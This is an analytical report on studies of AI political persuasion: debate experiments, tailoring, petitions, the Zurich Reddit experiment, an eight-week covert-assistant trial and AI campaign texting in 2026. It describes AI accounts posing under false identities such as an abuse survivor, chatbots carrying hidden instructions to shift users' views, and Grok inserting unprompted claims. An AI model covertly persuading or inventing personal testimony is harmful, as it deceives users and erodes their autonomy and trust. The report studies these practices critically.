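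In the two experiments, the only refusal to argue a side came from a Claude model. Other Claude models had refused most of the requests for state-backed propaganda in *InfoOps Bench*. The minimum wage is an ordinary subject of debate, and a covert operator can make the same request as a student preparing for a seminar.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people typing live, including debaters, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000.

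| Persuader | Effect, in points on a 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best survey workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

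This limit matters for a covert persona, because a chatbot that produces 294 words in a second will not pass for human. A chatbot that has to seem human may therefore be only about as persuasive as a very good debater, and its remaining advantage would be the number of conversations it can hold at once.

Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. An operator who wants only to persuade the person in the conversation therefore has little reason to check a chatbot's facts.

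The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be explained by participants giving the answer they think researchers want, as sometimes happens in paid studies. Because the effect declines so steeply, an operator has reason to start conversations shortly before an election or to repeat them.

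### How much does tailoring add?

In the largest tests, tailored messages work only slightly better than one good message for everybody.

The first tests, published in 2024, used written messages instead of conversations. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite political adverts for people who score high or low on the personality trait of openness to experience. People rated ChatGPT's adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. The result for GPT-3 was just short of statistical significance. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a similar experiment, in which people gave higher ratings to messages that matched their political ideology and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages.

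These results are weak evidence that tailoring works. People may call an advert persuasive without changing their minds. Both experiments also compared matching messages with mismatched ones, and a mismatched message may do worse than a generic one, which would make tailoring look more effective than it is.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages tailored to correct facts about the reader with messages tailored to false facts and with generic messages, and measured people's views. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four issues, using up to nine facts about each reader for the tailored ones. Messages based on correct facts moved people's views by 4.83 points, messages based on false facts by 3.12, and the best generic message by 6.20. The difference between the correctly tailored and generic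 messages was not statistically significant, and adding more facts did not clearly make messages more persuasive.

On whether the US should support NATO, correctly tailored messages had an effect of 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones only 0.96. An operator with an out-of-date voter database could therefore do worse than one with no data. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports similar results for charity appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong person consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies.

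In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts said they expected other models or methods to show a benefit from tailoring messages. One possibility was that conversation would make better use of personal data than a single message could. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages over a generic one.

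*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that seemed to show a large benefit. In it, 900 people took part in 600 short debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a participant ending up closer to its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had none.

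The study's best-known figure is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is another way to express the 81.2% higher odds, which mean 1.812 wins for every loss, and 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 64.4%. The figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of using the data.

Only a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The original article reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error and changed the P value to 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. The best estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. By the same conversion,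 tailored GPT-4 would beat the untailored version about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

The *Levers* study measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely. It tested three ways of using personal data, including a reward model that picked replies to suit the individual. On average these added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Since the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, tailoring made it less than 5% more effective, about the same gain as holding 105 generic conversations instead of 100.

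| Study | What the model knew about the person | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Less well-matched adverts | Slightly higher ratings with ChatGPT |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine political and demographic facts | Best generic message | 4.83 points against 6.20, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
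| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, in some tests with nine further facts | Same chatbots without the information | 0.43 points higher |

These results are compatible, because the range in the debate experiment includes small effects like the one in the *Levers* study. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to detect such an effect reliably.

Tailoring may also have helped more in the debates because of how they were designed. Participants had to defend an assigned side, so what they wrote revealed little about their real opinions, and the six facts were almost all the information GPT-4 had about them. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, which made the choice of argument more important. In the *Levers* study, even a chatbot without personal data could read people's objections and answer them, and it had space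 for many arguments. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding personal data to a conversation that already adapts to the person. This kind of adaptation may also explain some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message.

The election experiments show why the comparison group matters. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an analysis after the first three experiments suggested that tailoring was the chatbots' most effective strategy. The researchers then ran a fourth experiment with a comparison group who received untailored answers, and tailoring apparently gave no benefit. The earlier result may have arisen because people who are open to persuasion tell a chatbot more about themselves, which gives it more to tailor its answers to. Tailoring would then be correlated with persuasion without causing it.

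Salvi and colleagues did not give their models a person's address or neighbourhood, and neither did *Levers*. A message about the closure of the reader's local hospital might work better than one tailored only to age and party. The small effects are a reason to doubt claims about ultra-local persuasion, but neither study tested it directly.

### Petitions, donations and other actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote or donate, and a changed opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with real petitions, collecting 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The petitions came from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Woodland Trust. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign,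 without revealing this aim. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

Talking to a chatbot raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Participants in the first experiment also gave the sponsoring organisation 4.9% more of their bonus, or about 8 pence. The chatbots got people to work slightly harder at a dull clicking task that raised money, but that result depended largely on a single petition about child poverty.

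Different strategies worked best for changing people's minds and for getting signatures. Telling the model to present facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it ranked last of eight strategies for signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others. Helping people make a concrete plan to act came second, at 21.2 points.

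The researchers then checked whether the conditions with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on signing. They found almost no correlation, with coefficients of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Ranking chatbots by how far they change opinions may therefore be a poor way to predict which would win more signatures.

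But a correlation across only eight strategies is imprecise. The measured value of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. And because the correlation compares strategies rather than individuals, a person's opinion may still affect whether that person signs.

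The conversations mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Voter data may therefore be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for choosing what to say. An operator who knows which residents already agree could send them all the same message asking them to act, and not contact the others.

Participants could sign a petition in a minute, as soon as the conversation ended, whereas voting often means making a trip weeks later. A test with donations suggests that the delay matters. In the last of their experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance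 to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect of either.

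## Covert persuasion in everyday settings: two field experiments

Two field experiments tested covert persuasion in conversations that people had started for their own reasons, whereas researchers pay people in survey experiments to discuss politics with a chatbot. In one, researchers put AI accounts with invented identities on a Reddit forum without telling anyone. In the other, volunteers used an everyday chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against one of their views.

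### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. People can publicly award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that shifts their view, and the team used deltas to measure persuasion.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished draft, explains how the software worked. It skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three kinds of reply:

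- Generic replies, for which the models saw only the post.
- Personalised replies, for which another model first read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community-style replies, from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software produced 16 drafts, and a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The winning draft was posted after a delay of at least ten minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

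| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The generic replies earned deltas about six times as often as human replies. The human figure includes hasty replies, but the generic replies also had a higher success rate than about 98% of people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

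Personal data made little difference. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 160 posts, and personalised and generic replies differed by about two deltas. The experiment was too small to detect a benefit from tailoring as slight as the one found in the largest survey experiments.

The headline rates may be too high. The AI accounts had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the team excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. People who lose interest in a discussion may be more likely to delete their post and less likely to award a delta. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%, which is still nearly three times the human rate. The team did not state whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts, so it is unclear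 which comparison is fairer.

### Why the forum was a favourable setting

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the forum describes itself as a place for an opinion "you accept may be flawed". Anyone who posts there has chosen the subject, admitted some doubt and asked for counter-arguments, and will probably read the replies. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. On most of the internet, an operator would first have to get a stranger's attention and then interest them in a subject they had not raised.

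Deltas also tend to overstate persuasion. In an example from the draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects awarded a delta to a reply that raised factors they had ignored, but they may still have supported the proposal. The team did not survey people before and after, so nobody knows how far their views moved or whether the change lasted even a day. Deltas also provide little information about the many people who read a discussion without commenting.

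### False testimony

The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments from an archive that the forum's moderators released. Of these, 43% claimed an identity, 65% appealed to first-hand experience and only 4% mentioned formal credentials. Almost all (93%) disagreed with the other person, but 73% also conceded something.

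Human writers on the forum seem to argue differently. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier research in which most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. But they did not compare human and AI replies to the same posts, and they used a language model to label the comments, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Readers usually can't check what a stranger says about their own life. A false claim to have survived abuse gives them false evidence, even when the rest of the argument is sound. The team did not randomly assign some replies to omit the false identities, so it is unknown whether those identities made the comments more persuasive. The archive also does not record which kind of reply each comment was.

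According to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems that users didn't notice, since the forum's rules discourage such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to assure members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. The team had tried to launch 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit itself had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users, Ho reports. The remaining 13 posted only about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets around 7,000.

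### Consent and the abandoned paper

The forum bans undisclosed AI content. Its moderators learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. They announced it to members on 26 April and wrote that they would have refused permission (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025).

The researchers replied that people had to be unaware of the experiment, as they would be with a real manipulator. They also argued that the setting was ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. But members who had agreed to hear opposing arguments from people had not agreed to read false testimony or have a model guess their ethnicity. In its instructions to the profiling model, the team falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

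The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments they had originally proposed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The committee formally warned the principal investigator. The university at first defended publication, saying the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They also said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed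 AI-based study*. The short draft is therefore likely to remain the only account of their results.

The experiment may have harmed the forum even if it did not harm individual members. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### Having a conversation and being offered one

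The Zurich team reached people who were already waiting for an argument. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is usually harder than persuading them once they are talking.

Survey experiments mostly skip the hard part, because their participants have already agreed to talk. An operator needs to know the average effect on everybody who gets the offer of a conversation, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer does nothing to people who ignore it, then:

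effect of the offer = share of people who have the conversation × effect of the conversation on them

The cost of campaigning also depends on how many people agree to talk. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model's fees are only cents per conversation, so most of that money presumably goes toward finding people to talk to.

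A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to look for people to persuade, because users start conversations with the chatbot every day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. The claims were hard to miss. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler version would work.

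### The eight-week experiment

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. They could also import their preferences from an AI they already used. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

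- The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, after eight weeks, they had a single conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their minds about UBI.

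Following hidden instructions, the assistant argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. It could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation naturally led there.

The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs, money and automation. They also paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. Unlike the Reddit users, all participants had consented to a study and knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

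The final survey asked three questions about UBI. The researchers combined the answers and measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one overt conversation moved them about ten times as far, by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points.

The researchers also treated one question, on a UBI of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. Covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, while the overt conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its plausible range for the vote runs from a 1.6-point shift against the intended direction to a 3.7-point shift in favor of it, and no effect appeared in any of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks.

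### Were there too few openings?

The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject at all, so the assistant had no chance to persuade them.

The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest for all three groups, and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. A more divisive subject would have come up even less often, since only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

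If a shortage of openings were the whole explanation, people who did encounter the subject should have moved about as far as those who had the overt conversation. Assuming the instructions had no effect on anyone who never encountered UBI, the effect on those who did is:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD

That is only about a sixth of 0.36, so most of the gap remains. Velez and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD, because they count only people who heard the assistant argue the side it was supposed to. Sometimes it mentioned UBI without doing so. The hidden instructions raised the share who heard that side by 51 percentage points, and 0.034 divided by 0.51 is about 0.067. (The small difference comes from rounding.)

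| What the researchers tested | Effect in SD | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, averaged over the whole group | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert persuasion, per person who heard the assigned side | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| Hidden slant in a set conversation about social media | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| One overt conversation about UBI | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

On these figures, two factors multiply to produce the tenfold gap. About half of the people never heard the argument, which halves the average effect. Among those who did hear it, the effect was about a fifth as large as the effect of an overt conversation.

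### Brief mentions and sustained argument

When the assistant raised UBI, its sentences naming the policy typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But those who heard the assigned side argued did so in an average of 2.7 conversations, or very roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. That is about 70% of the overt total, yet the effect was a fifth as large, so the amount of text is probably not the whole explanation. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is also easy to ignore, whereas the overt chatbot could stay on the subject and answer each objection.

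To test whether more remarks would persuade people more, the researchers ran each person's earlier conversations through the assistant again and predicted how often it would find a chance to persuade them. The third of the group with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not change more.

The arguments against UBI were particularly weak, because the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. Covert persuasion moved supporters of UBI by 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 SD. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. Supporters were therefore not harder to persuade in general, and the hedged remarks may have given them less reason to change their minds.

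Some of the gap may come from timing. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but people in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. In one of the survey experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD. It would then be twice the covert effect per person who heard the assigned side, rather than five times. The researchers didn't measure whether the overt effect faded, because they dropped a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the covert effect was.

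They did look at people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. For those who heard the assigned side, they estimated an effect of 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. People's own behaviour determined who was in this group, so the estimate is only suggestive, but it is consistent with part of the covert effect having faded.

A side experiment on the same platform helps rule out another explanation, that hidden instructions don't work. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.168 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no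 longer distinguishable from zero.

Hidden instructions can therefore change minds when a whole conversation is about the subject. The side experiment cannot show how much of the UBI gap this accounts for, because it used a different subject and compared slanted answers with balanced ones. Its analysis was also not preregistered. The models were able to persuade people about UBI in a test before the launch, when single conversations moved members of an online survey panel by 0.56 SD (DeepSeek) and 0.82 SD (Claude).

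### The cost of arguing harder

A company could get a larger effect by having its assistant raise a subject more often or argue for longer, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, the covert group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment.

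Persuasion can work even when people notice it. People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet the overt chatbot still changed far more minds than the covert assistant. The danger for a company is that users leave or the press finds out. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers suddenly become more political.

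### Other subjects, operators and audiences

The experiment tested one little-discussed policy, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, where people have firmer views. Opportunities to persuade people would also be scarce, since only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterms, even though the elections were weeks away.

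The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, while somebody might use an assistant for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up, but they would probably have missed a very slow one. Besides adding a few lines of instructions, a determined company could steer the model's web searches towards slanted sources or train it to persuade, and the experiment tested neither.

We can learn little from these results about an operator who poses as a human contact. Such an operator can introduce a subject, return to it the next day and draw on a relationship built over weeks, whereas a chatbot company has to wait for its users to bring the subject up. The Reddit accounts had false identities, but they replied to strangers who had asked for arguments, and nearly always replied only once. A later section describes an Iranian campaign that held conversations under a false identity.

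Small effects can matter if an operator reaches enough people. If a chatbot had ten million users and covert persuasion moved 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election if they lived in the right places. But the experiment can't establish that covert persuasion shifts answers to a yes-or-no question by as much as 1 percentage point, or at all. To detect a 1-point effect reliably, a similar experiment would need about 37,000 people to complete the final survey. This one had 2,566.

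## AI texting with voters in the 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, dozens of American campaigns texted voters without hiding who was behind the messages, and let a language model answer the replies. Unlike covert operators, the companies that sell this service publish how many people reply.

Campaigns tried using AI to call voters before they tried using it to text them. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a voice bot named Ashley to call likely primary voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley had made thousands of calls. The bot told people that it was an AI and was recording them, and it offered to put them in touch with a person when it couldn't answer. Swenson's *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* describes a test in which Ashley answered accurately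 about Daniels's positions but gave false information when the conversation moved to other subjects.

### How a texting bot works

According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a campaign gives a vendor the candidate's biography, policies and event details. The vendor loads this material into a language model, along with instructions on how to talk to voters. The campaign then sends a short opening text to people on its list, and the model replies to anyone who answers.

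The vendor Convos started in 2025 and advises clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and about 50 in the first half of 2026 (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

Carroll has said that Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaign texting agents run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. Both can be true if the model writes the sentences and the facts come from the client's data. This should reduce invented answers, though it can't rule them out. It also means voters hear only what the client wants to tell them.

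The vendors also sell what they learn from voters. Convos tells each client which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News. Another vendor, aKillion, works with the texting company Subtext. Its bot answers in the candidate's voice, and the software adds every exchange to that voter's file and groups voters by what they have said.

According to Subtext, aKillion's bot passes sensitive or complex conversations to a member of staff, yet needs no "manual oversight". The software must therefore detect these conversations itself, and staff may never see the ones it misses. *Campaigns & Elections* says that Convos stops texting people who ask it to stop, but describes no handover to staff.

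### The Wisconsin campaign

On 7 April 2026, Wisconsin voters elected Chris Taylor, a liberal appeals court judge, to the state Supreme Court over the conservative Maria Lazar. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Taylor's campaign said it could not control outside groups. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, appears to be the man who was Daniels's spokesperson during the Ashley calls.

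One message invited questions about Taylor's record and introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant standing by". Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, a response rate of about 0.9%. Deseret News reported the figure as more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

A higher figure of 21,000 conversations, or 1.9% of the people texted, has also been reported. Both figures could be right if some voters had several conversations, since Convos lets people text the number again at any time during the campaign. The number of people matters more for estimating votes, so 10,000 is the better starting point.

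Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that outreach on this scale had not been possible before. But if each conversation took a person ten minutes, 10,000 of them would take about 1,700 hours, or three weeks' full-time work for 14 people, and a well-funded group could hire that many. People would find it harder to match a chatbot's speed, because replies arrive in a rush after each batch of texts. Carroll argues similarly in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that campaigns have learned to send texts in bulk but not to manage the answers.

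### From texts to conversations

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a third vendor, told Javaid that by July 2026 the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts. He also said 5 to 10% of people respond.

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a campaign can text the same person many times. If 25,000 conversations came from 5% of the people contacted, Vector texted 500,000 people about five times each. If they came from 10%, it texted 250,000 people about ten times each. The 2.5 million may also include the bot's own replies, and a person who replies only "stop" may count as a response but not as a conversation.

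| Campaign or vendor | Sent to | Answers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos in Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 people (0.9%) | Not reported |
| Vector Political | Unknown number of people, 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1% of texts) | 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts |
| aKillion | Unknown number of people, nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 replies (2% of texts) | 115 donations |

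All of these numbers come from companies or clients that benefit from reporting a high response rate, and aKillion's appear slightly inconsistent. Subtext reports that nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors. That would be about 200 donors if everyone who replied counted as engaged, but there were only 115 donations. The figures would be consistent if only about 820 people counted as engaged. Fewer than 1% of recipients opted out, but that could still mean up to 700 people, half as many as replied.

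Subtext also claims that people open 98% of text messages. Senders can't tell whether anybody has opened an ordinary text, and Apple now offers filters that can move unwanted texts out of the main inbox, so it is unclear how many of the 1.1 million people in Wisconsin saw the invitation.

### How many votes could the conversations move?

An upper bound comes from applying the largest relevant effect to everyone who replied. In the eight-week experiment, one overt conversation about universal basic income moved support by 21 percentage points. If 21,000 different voters in Wisconsin had shifted by that much, the bot would have won over about 4,400 people:

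21,000 × 0.21 ≈ 4,400

With 10,000 voters, the bound is 2,100, or 0.2% of the people texted. Each person who switched from Lazar to Taylor would change the margin by two votes, and each new Taylor voter would change it by one.

The true number is probably far lower, partly because most exchanges are short. If Wisconsin resembled Vector's campaigns, only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 10,000 people exchanged ten or more texts. A 21-point shift only among them would be 210 to 420 people. The messages are also short, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI is less persuasive when it has to write briefly and at human speed.

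The people who reply may also be harder to persuade than people in a survey panel. Velez and colleagues found that voters who accepted their emailed invitation were more politically engaged than registered voters in general. If the same is true of texts, many who replied had already made up their minds, and some already supported Taylor.

Voters are usually harder to persuade about candidates than about unfamiliar policies, but this race may have been an exception. Bachman said most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the vote. The race was also much quieter than the previous year's, so the bot's messages competed with fewer adverts. Candidates and outside groups spent $144.5 million on the previous year's race, whereas the two candidates in 2026 raised only $6.5 million between them, according to Vorpahl and Howell (2026).

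The starter texts might have influenced more people than the conversations did. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* cites a 2018 study by Tech for Campaigns, in which people who received a text were 1% more likely to vote. If that means one extra voter for every hundred people texted, 1.1 million texts would bring out 11,000 more voters. If those voters split 55 to 45 in Taylor's favour, her margin over Lazar would grow by 1,100 votes. Texts sent without AI could have had the same effect.

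Even that may be too high for 2026. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. Wisconsin residents received an estimated 46 million political texts in one month of an earlier campaign, or about 13 per registered voter.

In a smaller race, there are also fewer people to text, so the conversations would not have more influence on the result. If a group texted 60,000 voters in a state legislative district and 0.9% replied, the bot would have about 550 conversations and could win over at most 115 people, which is still 0.2% of those texted. That would matter only in an extremely close contest. The Wisconsin election was one of the most lopsided statewide races in years, so the bot almost certainly did not decide it.

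### What a proper test would need

No vendor or campaign appears to have published a controlled test of a texting bot since the midterms. Taylor's victory can't substitute for one.

A campaign could test its texts by sending them to a random half of its list and comparing the two halves. Turnout is fairly easy to measure because public records show who voted. But the ballot is secret, so the campaign would have to ask people whom they voted for. To reliably detect an effect of 0.2 percentage points, it would need answers from about a million people in each half.

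Randomising people after they reply would be much cheaper. Half could talk to the AI and half could get a link to the candidate's website. With 5,000 people in each group, a survey could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, provided nearly everyone answered it. This would measure what the conversation adds beyond the website link, but not the effect of the starter text.

### Disclosure and consent

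*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) points out that there is no federal law on the use of AI in elections. Campaigns have to follow general telephone law and whatever their state requires.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans using an autodialler to call people's mobile phones without their consent. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, treats texts as calls. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that equipment is an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts numbers from a voter file usually doesn't, so campaigns can generally text people who never agreed to it. Having a person send each text reduces the legal risk further. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that people write and send almost all opening texts, and the AI takes over when somebody replies.

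The rules for voice bots are stricter. In early 2024, a robocall with a fake version of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the state's primary. The FCC then ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the 1991 law. Such calls remain legal with the recipient's consent, although Wisconsin Public Radio describes the ruling as making them illegal. A campaign would now need that consent to call mobile phones using Ashley, or using the AI callers that a Republican operative described as coming soon in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The ruling does not cover written messages.

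California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate with someone in California online in order to influence their vote, if the user intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity and deceive them about the content of the message. Clear disclosure protects the user from liability. As passed, the law has two limits that matter here:

- It requires an intent to deceive, so a campaign that merely fails to mention the bot may not break it.
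- It defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, without mentioning text messages.

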